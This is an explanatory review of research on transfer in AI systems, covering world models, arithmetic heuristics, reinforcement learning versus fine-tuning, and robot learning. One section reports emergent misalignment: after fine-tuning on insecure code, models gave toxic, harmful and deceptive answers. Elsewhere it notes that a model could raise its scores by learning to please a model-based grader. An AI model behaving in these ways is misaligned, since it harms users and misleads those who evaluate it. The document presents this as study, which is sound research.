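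Forces appeared clearly, with an R² of about 0.999, only when the researchers let the network see no more than the two most recent positions. A standard approximation from physics suggests why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions supply everything on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only those two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave more accurate long-range predictions.

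Both sides can use this result. It weakens the claim that transformers can't learn physical laws, because modest changes were enough without programming in the law of gravity. But the training objective rewarded accurate prediction, and fitting an ellipse gave better predictions than using the law of gravity, which would have carried over to other problems. The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, which fits Sutton's view that people deserve the credit when deep learning generalizes. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, in which every star has the same gravitational pull, and looked for forces with probes instead of repeating the fine-tuning test. A clear representation of force makes transfer to force problems more likely, but their experiment did not measure that transfer.

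### Arithmetic from many partial rules

General-purpose language models provide similar evidence. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J answer short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a network mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and recorded how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

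The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responded to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 by slightly raising the probability of numbers in that range. Several rules together can produce the answer even though no single rule does. If one rule favors numbers from 150 to 180, another favors numbers ending in 8, and a third favors numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

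Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics", and it lies between memorizing a table and following a method. The rules can handle sums that weren't in the training data, but only if the numbers fall within the ranges they cover, while the column method that children learn has no such limit. An analysis of Othello-GPT posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 likewise found a bag of heuristics where Li and colleagues had found an internal representation of the board. Both findings can be true, because a collection of partial rules can compute a nearly correct board.

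The arithmetic experiment measured what a network does when it must produce the answer in one step. A model that writes out its working, or runs a short program, can use the column method even if its internal arithmetic still relies on partial rules. Those rules are therefore weaker evidence about a whole system, including its harness and tools, than about the network alone.

### Larger and newer models

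Most of the networks described so far were small, and researchers trained many of them for a single experiment. Repeating the tests on leading commercial models is difficult because outsiders usually can't inspect or freely retrain them. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models seating puzzles for three people. When two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a consistent model should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test of consistency. The best of the eight models scored 0.53.

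For their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the orbit problem to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can recite Newton's law, but this did not ensure that they would apply it. However, the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models partly had to guess what the task was, and the experiment covered only five solar systems.

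*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in November 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models read descriptions of nine simple games and wrote a formal version of each, listing the players, states, actions and probabilities so that a planning program could use it. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a working version, but only 28 of these exactly matched the researchers' own version over the first three moves. The most common fault was structure that the researchers' version did not contain.

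The scores may reflect writing style as much as understanding. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference in eight of 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in one, while Llama 3.3, an older and much weaker model, matched it in nine. The comparison can penalize a model for dividing a game into finer states than the researchers did, even if the model's rules are sound. Djaffal and colleagues also switched off reasoning, so the models could not work through a game before answering. A description that a model writes, like the notes some models keep while playing unfamiliar games, is also not the same as the representation inside its network. The study is better evidence that working code can describe the wrong game than that current models lack internal world models.

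### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Skeptics such as LeCun argue that AI systems need world models to become generally capable. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this claim. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals, its behavior must already contain an accurate model of its environment. The skeptics' opponents can also use this result, because it holds however developers trained the agent.

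The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent has at least two actions, it can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a tool, opening a panel and then replacing a part, or a choice between several such sequences. Two numbers describe the agent's competence. One is n, the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence it can handle. The other is δ, its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, the agent is at least 80% as likely as the best agent to achieve each goal.

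The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a push opens a stiff door. They can give a robot a goal that it can meet either by having the door open at most three times in ten pushes or by having it open more than three times. The robot must commit to one option with its first action, and a competent robot will usually choose the likelier one. They can then replace three with four, five, six and so on until the robot's choice switches. If it switches at around seven, its behavior implies that a push works about 70% of the time. Similar questions about every state and action reveal the whole model.

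If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 when n is 11 and about 0.08 when n is 101. Long goals require accuracy even from an unreliable agent, since the limit is about 0.07 when δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001. The bound is much looser for rare events relative to their probability. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.2 and n = 101 could be off by 0.005, five times the true value. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model.

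They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and requires them to handle a narrower set of goals.

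The failures with taxi routes don't contradict the theorem, because it applies only to agents that already succeed at a suitable range of goals, and the shortest-path network could complete a trip only if nothing interrupted it. The theorem also can't show that a particular language model has a world model until someone establishes how competent that language model is. Nor does it show that an agent uses the world model its behavior contains, for example to plan.

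Adapting to a new environment is harder than adapting to new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues point out that it requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. Suppose an agent has learned that a car's warning light comes on whenever the engine overheats. That may be all it needs to know while it drives the same car. In a car with a broken light, it also needs to know that overheating turns on the light, and not the other way round.

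The theorem does not cover transfer between very different domains. An agent trained separately for a law office and a plumber's workshop could meet all of the theorem's conditions in both, with two accurate models that share nothing.

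## Does training in one domain improve performance in another?

The most direct test of transfer is to train a model in domain A but not domain B, and compare its scores in B before and after. The difference is the zero-shot transfer from A to B. Unlike a correlation between benchmark scores, this difference isolates the effect of the training. Most published experiments of this kind use open models small enough for a university group to retrain, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

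### What else could raise the score?

A model trained in one domain may improve in another only because it has learned to answer in a form the grading program can read. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores below that is probably not giving its answers in a readable form, and some other versions in the study scored only about 1%.

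Researchers can check for this by training a second copy on the same examples with wrong answers, known as shuffled or corrupted labels. The second copy sees the same format but can't learn the right rules, so only the first copy's lead over it counts as transfer. This check is especially important for Qwen models. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which these models improved markedly at mathematics even when the rewards were random or incorrect. Such rewards contain no mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

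The pretraining data also usually covers domain B, so training in domain A may only prompt the model to use what it had already learned about B. Ruling this out requires control over the pretraining data, which in practice means training a model from scratch.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason, many of them mainly on mathematics. They tested the models on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning such as science, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each benchmark they calculated the relative gain over the original model, (new score − old score) / old score, and averaged these gains within each group. Their transferability index is

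index = 100 × average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in mathematics

If a model improved by 50% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere, its index would be 20. A negative index means the model improved in mathematics but got worse elsewhere.

The index depended most consistently on the training method. All nine models that Huan and colleagues list as fine-tuned on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, although eight improved at other reasoning tasks. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning improved on both kinds of task.

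These models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from a larger model's correct solutions, and the other received a reward for each correct final answer.

| Benchmark | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
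|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

For other reasoning tasks, the published index is 79.6 for the reinforcement learning copy and 68.6 for the supervised one. Most of both figures comes from ACPBench, where the reinforcement learning copy's score rose by 511%, compared with 35% in science, 37% in programming and 7% on the medical exams. ACPBench is a multiple-choice test here, and the original model's score of 10.7 suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15 for reinforcement learning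 and about zero for supervised fine-tuning. The index is also unstable when a model gains little in mathematics, which is why a third copy, trained on solutions without long reasoning, reached 741.5.

The raw gains are better evidence than the index. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone added 11 points in programming and 15 in science, though the comparison included no copy trained on wrong answers. But part of its advantage over supervised training is that it did less damage, which isn't the same as transferring more. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement learning copy departed from the original model's most likely wording at 14 tokens, and the supervised copy at 158. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working for a hard problem.

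### Does the training method explain the difference?

Later studies attributed much of the gap to how long the models trained and on how much data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 20,480 worked solutions and found the same weak transfer after one pass through the data. Over eight passes, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above the original model's. Programming scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and science scores from 44.1% to 63.3%.

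Hou and colleagues' reinforcement learning run generated eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning usually shows a model only one. When they trained the supervised copy on as many attempts as the reinforcement learning copy had used, about 138,000, it did about as well outside mathematics. Most of those attempts were wrong, but the researchers suggest they still contained useful steps. The training method may still matter in some settings. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples improved on standard mathematics tests only at the reinforcement learning stage.

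Additional training of the same kind increased transfer. This result matters more for the transfer argument because it counts against the third premise, at least for domains no further apart than those studied.

Ren and colleagues also provide one of the better examples of transfer from a narrow source. They trained the same Qwen model on long worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The model's programming score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown contains no science, so the model probably learned general problem-solving methods, such as checking results and backtracking from dead ends. Learning the answer format is unlikely to explain the whole science gain, because training on varied mathematics solutions with the long reasoning removed raised that score only to 48.3%.

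Weaker models benefited less. A version with 8 billion weights gained only two points in science after training on Countdown, and Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models imitate the length of the solutions without learning the method. If transfer grows with a model's ability, experiments on small models will underestimate it in large ones, but two or three model sizes are too few to establish that trend.

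### Which domains benefit?

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen models, each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six domains, and tested every copy on all six. They continued each run until its scores leveled off, so that early progress in following instructions would not distort the comparison. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables improved mainly when the model practiced those tasks directly.

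The contrast was sharpest on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. Three models with 7 billion weights each, which other groups had trained on mathematics and science, scored 1 or less out of 100, even with partial credit. A model of the same size trained on all six domains scored 39.4. Cheng and colleagues suspect that almost any practice in reasoning brings out skills in mathematics, programming and science because pretraining covered those subjects heavily. They did not test this explanation by varying the pretraining data.

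Training in one domain can also lower performance in another. When Cheng and colleagues restricted the mathematics training to harder problems, the model did better at mathematics but scored 73.1% on an easy programming test, compared with 82.3% after training on the full range. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) likewise found that mathematics training often lowered programming scores, but it helped with puzzles. The two studies got different results for puzzles, which suggests that a label like "logic" covers tasks with little in common.

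Transfer between two domains can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation greatly improved reasoning and programming, while training on problems with checkable answers improved conversation much less. In *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual puzzles and games, training on a broad set of puzzles improved performance on other kinds, but training on a narrow set could reduce it, and skill at one game rarely carried over to another.

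### Predicting what a computer will do next

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a language model to predict how a computer environment responds to an action. In the terminal domain, for example, the model reads a session of typed commands, then predicts what the screen will show after the next one. In one experiment, the team used only terminal sessions in the reinforcement learning stage, then tested the model on the terminal domain and three others.

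| Domain | Before | After | Relative gain | Share of the terminal's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 43% | 1 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 22% | about 0.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 58% | about 1.35 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 9% | about 0.2 |

The last column applies the idea behind the transferability index to each domain. For software engineering, the relative gain is 11.5 / 52.0, or 22%, which is about half of the terminal's 43%. Search started from a low score, which inflates its relative gain, so its figure of 1.35 isn't evidence that the model learned more about search engines than about terminals. In points, search and software engineering each gained about 0.8 times as much as the terminal, and tool calls gained about 0.35 times as much.

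The Qwen team concludes that the model learned general facts about environments, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. This is plausible because a missing file causes similar problems in a terminal and in a software project. But the held-out scores rose within the first ten training steps, which seems fast for learning much about how computers behave. Another language model graded each prediction against the real output for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The training reward relied mainly on the same five criteria, so the model could have improved in every domain by learning to produce outputs that such a grader scores highly. Training a copy on mismatched outputs would have helped separate these explanations, but the team reports no such control.

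The experiment began with an internal version of Qwen3.5. The released version scored 46.1 on terminals without any training in prediction, so the terminal training may have restored an ability that the internal version wasn't showing. This explanation works less well for software engineering, where the released model scored 47.6, compared with 63.5 in the experiment.

All four domains consist of text, and they overlap. Software engineering sessions, for instance, include terminal commands. The scores measure how well the model predicts an environment, not how well it acts in one. In a separate experiment, the Qwen team trained a model on prediction and then gave it tasks to carry out. Its success rate on terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its score on a test of calling software functions, which the prediction training had not included, rose from 62.3 to 71.3. This transfer is more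 useful because the model had practiced only single predictions but then had to choose a series of actions.

### Transfer within a family of tasks

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested a model on List Functions, a collection of tasks that each have a hidden rule for turning one list into another, such as reversing it. The model sees a few examples and must apply the rule to a new list. After training on 128 of these tasks, the model solved 40% of cases in 60 tasks it had never seen. A control copy, trained on the same prompts with wrong answers, solved 6%.

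The original model scored zero because it wrote out explanations when the grading required a bare list. Comparing only the scores before and after training would therefore have attributed all 40 points to transfer. The control shows that learning the format could account for about six points, leaving 34 for skill at working out rules.

The same researchers found no transfer between algorithms that require mostly different skills. They trained a model on 21 classic algorithms, including methods for sorting lists and searching networks, and tested it on eight others, where it did no better than before the training. They call this a "weak null" because the model had scored close to zero on those eight from the start. A test that hard could easily have missed a small improvement.

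They also took programming problems with solutions in five languages, trained models on the solutions in four of them, and asked for the same programs in the fifth. One model's success rate went from 28% to 30% and another's from 29% to 27%, both within the range of chance. This result is surprising because the task required only near transfer. But both models had learned all five languages in pretraining, and 60 further training steps may have added little, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that the models keep their knowledge of each language separate.

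### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one task sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts, an effect that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was given an educational purpose. These controls rule out the data's format as the cause, and the educational version suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

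Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in four GPT and Qwen models when compared with copies trained on secure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training on insecure code raised GPT-4o's score on a measure of deception by 23 percentage points, but it also cites a study that found no effect in one Qwen3 model.

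Programming and general conversation have little surface content in common, so emergent misalignment refutes the claim that training in one domain never affects behavior in a distant one. It is much weaker evidence for useful far transfer, because the models transferred a tendency to behave badly, which required no new knowledge. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples could suppress the effect, even when they came from a different domain than the bad ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict some of the variation in its behavior afterward. Both findings fit the view that the training selected a pattern of behavior that the model had acquired earlier.

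### New knowledge or knowledge from pretraining?

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies suggesting that fine-tuning mainly reshapes what a model already does. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested the role of pretraining directly by building small models of 100 million weights from scratch. Their arithmetic problems used the same kinds of calculation in different settings, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools.

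During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in setting A, but only a few very simple problems, or none, in setting B. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When B had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models still failed to transfer their skill to B. With 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in B, although the B problems in pretraining had needed only two operations.

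A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model already produces occasionally. If a model never solves a problem in B, it gets no reward to learn from. If it can solve a few, it can build on those successes. In this experiment, reinforcement learning taught the models a new skill, combining simple steps in an unfamiliar setting, but it could not teach them the steps themselves. The result comes from very small models and artificial problems. The experiment also doesn't test transfer from A alone, since half of the later practice was in B.

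All of these experiments tested transfer between moderately different domains. An arithmetic game and a science exam cover different subjects, but both involve written problems with checkable answers, and checking and backtracking help with both. None of the experiments moved from text to physical work, as research on robots does. The results rule out the strong form of the second premise, that current systems show no transfer between different subjects, but not the weaker form, that these systems transfer less than people do, because none of the experiments gave people the same training for comparison.

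If a model needs some exposure to a domain in pretraining before training in another domain can help there, skeptics can argue that its breadth comes largely from what its training covered. Optimists can answer that it may need only a little exposure. Pretraining on the web probably provides that much for most subjects people write about, but perhaps not for skills people rarely put into words.

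## Does knowledge learned from text and video carry over to robots and cars?

Physical skill is a hard case for transfer from text, because people write down little of what they know about lifting, pouring or braking. In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University (NYU), said that AI already beats most people at most problems a person could solve on paper. Yann LeCun replied by pointing to house cats, domestic robots and teenage drivers. Both can be right, since a system may be excellent at written problems and still clumsy at physical tasks. Their exchange doesn't settle how much skill at the former helps with the latter.

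LeCun expanded on these examples in September, in a keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese translation, he described a cat that reaches the top of a tall cabinet by bouncing off walls and furniture. He said engineers can build a robot physically capable of this, but can't make it smart enough to do it on its own. A ten-year-old, he added, can clear a table and load a dishwasher with almost no teaching. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, nearly always without crashing, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere.

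These examples show a real gap but don't establish its cause, since cats and teenagers also benefit from evolution and years of earlier experience. LeCun attributes the gap to language models learning from the wrong data with the wrong objective.

### LeCun's case against language models

His first claim is that text is a thin record of the world. By his estimate, a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need about 400,000 years to read. He compares this with what a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes:

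2 million nerve fibers × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The 雷峰网 translation gives 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours, and 16,000 is the figure that fits his total.

The two totals are less comparable than they look, because bytes measure the size of data, not how much anyone can learn from it. An hour of staring at a wall counts as much as an hour of watching someone cook. People born blind receive far less of this data and still become fully intelligent, though they have touch and movement. Many current models also train on images and video. The claim is most convincing for facts that are rarely written down, such as how firmly to hold an egg.

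LeCun's second claim is that predicting words doesn't extend to continuous, noisy data. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. The next frame may also depend on something the current one doesn't show, such as whether someone is about to walk into the room. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that must predict a single image minimizes its expected squared error by drawing a faint ball on each side, which matches neither outcome.

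Modern video generators avoid this by sampling one possible future instead of averaging them all. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video. Pixel prediction is therefore possible, so LeCun's objection has to be that it is a wasteful or unreliable way to choose actions.

His third claim is that planning requires a world model, which he says lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). He argues that a language model does no reasoning while it produces a single token, and that one way it makes up for this is by writing many more tokens than the answer needs.

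*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that LeCun confuses a model's interface with its representation. On this view, tokens are only the model's actions, and its hidden activations can encode the state of the world, as experiments showed for the board game Othello. Language models can also predict consequences in words. Zidan and colleagues describe WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict the result of each possible click on a website before choosing one. It did considerably better than systems that reacted without predicting. But they add that such predictions get much less accurate as the imagined sequence grows, and that language models are fragile on tasks that need physical understanding. LeCun's third claim is therefore too strong for tasks on websites, though it is more plausible for physical tasks such as working in a kitchen.

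### How joint-embedding prediction works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA for robots learns from recordings of what a camera saw and what the robot did:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current image into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. A predictor takes this representation and an action, such as moving the arm left, and outputs a guess at the next representation.
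3. The encoder turns the image that actually came next into a representation as well.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between the guess and the real one.

A JEPA doesn't have to generate images, so its encoder can leave out unpredictable details that a pixel generator must account for, such as the individual leaves on a tree outside the window.

This freedom means the encoder could give every image the same numbers. The predictor would then always be right, but the representation would be useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on driving, calls this collapse and describes the usual remedy, which is to add a term to the training objective that keeps the representations informative. Another option is to train the encoder beforehand and then hold it fixed.

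To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then imagines many sequences of actions and looks for

best actions = those that minimize ‖predicted final representation − goal representation‖

It carries out the first part of the best sequence, looks again and replans. Planning without generating pixels saves a lot of computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model from Meta, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes when planning involves generating pixels.

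The approach assumes that what an encoder can predict is roughly what matters. A car would be dangerous if its encoder left a pedestrian's next step out of its representation because that step is hard to predict.

### What has AMI Labs shown?

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). It has announced no product, and the evidence so far consists of research papers. In September, Michael Rabbat, one of its leaders, said the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026, summarizing a TechCrunch report).

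The most substantial work is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). Its five authors, including LeCun, all list AMI as an affiliation. *H-JEPA* stacks several JEPAs. The top one predicts furthest ahead and makes a rough plan, and its predictions become subgoals for the one below, and so on down to the level that moves the joints. A simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze in 18% of attempts with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four.

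The higher levels also learned to ignore detail, as LeCun argues they should, retaining the robot's position in the maze but not the pose of its legs. In another test, an irrelevant object jumped to a new place at random, and the higher levels retained less information about its position while still representing the robot's position clearly. On tasks that involved handling objects, however, Zhang and colleagues found little of this selective loss of detail. In one of those tasks, adding a third level made performance worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly.

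None of this tests far transfer. The planning trials took place in simulations with a fixed camera and background, after training on recordings from the same environments. The team used video of real robots only to compare its plans with what the recordings showed, so no robot carried out the plans.

AMI's researchers are also applying the design to other fields. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) cites a paper on financial data by Randall Balestriero, one of the H-JEPA authors, and presents this range as an argument for one framework that covers everything. But retraining the same design in each field is different from transferring knowledge between fields. Convolutional networks can be trained to classify either X-rays or street signs, for example, but a network trained only on X-rays can't classify street signs.

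Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reported on a comparison that LeCun and Balestriero published in late October. They say a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. That supports the claim that the kind of training data matters more than size. It is weaker evidence about robots, since a model can represent a scene well and still choose the wrong action.

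Meta, rather than LeCun's company AMI, ran the largest test of joint-embedding prediction on real robots, although one of the paper's senior authors has since joined AMI. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 types of robot. As computing power grew, prediction error fell along a smooth curve and success at tasks rose. Only models with at least 2 billion weights, trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations, could solve the simulated tasks that involved moving objects. On a real robot arm, the models received a picture of the goal and no practice at the task. Larger models succeeded more often, while smaller ones tended to open the gripper by accident and drop things.

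The same type of arm appeared in the training data, so the trial doesn't show transfer to an unfamiliar body. The trial is still relevant to the third premise of the transfer argument, that more training of the present kind will not supply what is missing. More training steadily improved physical skill, though it was the kind of training LeCun advocates, not next-word prediction.

### Robots built on language and vision models

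Most of LeCun's competitors start from a model pretrained on text and images from the web, then fine-tune it on robot recordings until it outputs movements. Transfer would help them because robot data is scarce. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that robots will not produce internet-scale data on handling objects in the foreseeable future, so most physical knowledge has to come from existing data. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public robot datasets and got about 15,000 hours of video, roughly as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake.

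In an early result from 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2, which started from web-trained models, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. It could move a can to a photograph of a celebrity who appeared nowhere in its robot data. RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so web training may not explain the whole improvement. RT-2 learned no new movements from the web, but it applied the motions in its robot data to new objects and new words.

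Pooling data across robots helped with the movements. Also in 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration combined recordings from 22 types of robot. One model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods five laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, the combined data didn't help a small model, and only a much larger one did better. The transfer was between different robots, usually doing similar table-top tasks.

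Newer systems have operated in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence designed its π0.5 model of April 2025 to clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The company said at the time that the robot didn't always succeed on the first try, and that the aim was to cope with new places rather than learn new skills.

A year later, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported "the first signs of compositional generalization", by which the company means recombining skills from different tasks to solve a new one. In its best result, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success, though the company had collected no folding data for that robot. According to The Decoder, the company says this matches experienced human operators trying the task on the same machine for the first time, but they were working it by remote control, which is much harder than folding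 a shirt by hand. The model had also learned folding on other robots, so it was transferring a known task to a new robot, which is nearer transfer than going from text to laundry.

The air fryer is a better but messier test of new tasks. One of the researchers recalled in BusinessGhana that the robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early experiment, and 95% of the time after the team spent about half an hour improving the wording of its instructions. Rewording the instructions can't have taught the model how to move, so it must already have had the skills it needed. But people decided what the robot should do, in what order, and how to word the instructions. Testing only the first wording would have suggested that the model couldn't transfer its skills, but the 95% success rate overstates how well it does so without human help.

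Video may help too. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence described how its models, as they grow, begin to apply what they learn from videos of people to robot tasks. If that trend holds, it would weaken the third premise, because there is far more video of people using their hands than of robots.

These results also help explain the November 2026 humanoid trial, in which general language models got no laundry into the washing machine. Those models had learned what a washing machine is for. The robots that fold shirts were trained on thousands of hours of recorded movement, which seems to supply much of what text does not.

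### Can a system predict well and still act badly?

Two studies from 2026 examine how robots turn predictions into actions. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that generate a video of the finished task and then infer the movements that would produce it. Either step could cause a failure, so the researchers trained a separate model to infer a robot's movements from pairs of video frames, then kept that model unchanged. They gave it either real recordings of tasks outside its training data or videos predicted by a world model. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on two sets of simulated tasks.

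| Source of the movements | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded movements, replayed | 72.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Inferred from recorded video | 57.0 | 65.3 | 60.7 |
| Inferred from video predicted by Cosmos | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Inferred from video predicted by Wan2.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The model that inferred movements worked fairly well on new tasks, so the problem was the predicted videos. Even with 50 attempts per task, neither world model scored above 7%. The videos looked plausible but were wrong about the gripper and its contact with the object, and the world models used much of their capacity on the background. This was a failure of near transfer, because the world models had trained on other tasks from the same simulators.

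It is also close to the waste LeCun complains about in pixel prediction. Zhao and colleagues kept predicting pixels but added a penalty for predicted frames that implied the wrong movements, and the success rate rose from near zero to 47%. Changing the objective fixed much of what had looked like an inability to generalize, so skeptics should be careful about treating one system's failure as a limit of the method.

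Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, found a related weakness in systems that predict representations, including the JEPA design that forms the bottom level of H-JEPA. A planner chooses between actions by comparing their predicted results, so different actions need to produce different predictions. The researchers trained one small network to recover the action from real before-and-after representations and another to recover it from predicted ones, then tested each network on the other's inputs.

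The swap revealed models whose predictions encoded the action in a way that real images do not. For example, a predictor might add one number to its output whenever the action is "push left" and another for "push right". A small network can then read the action perfectly from the prediction, but it fails on real images because they contain no such number. A planner that relies on these predictions is comparing possible futures by a feature that the real outcomes will not have.

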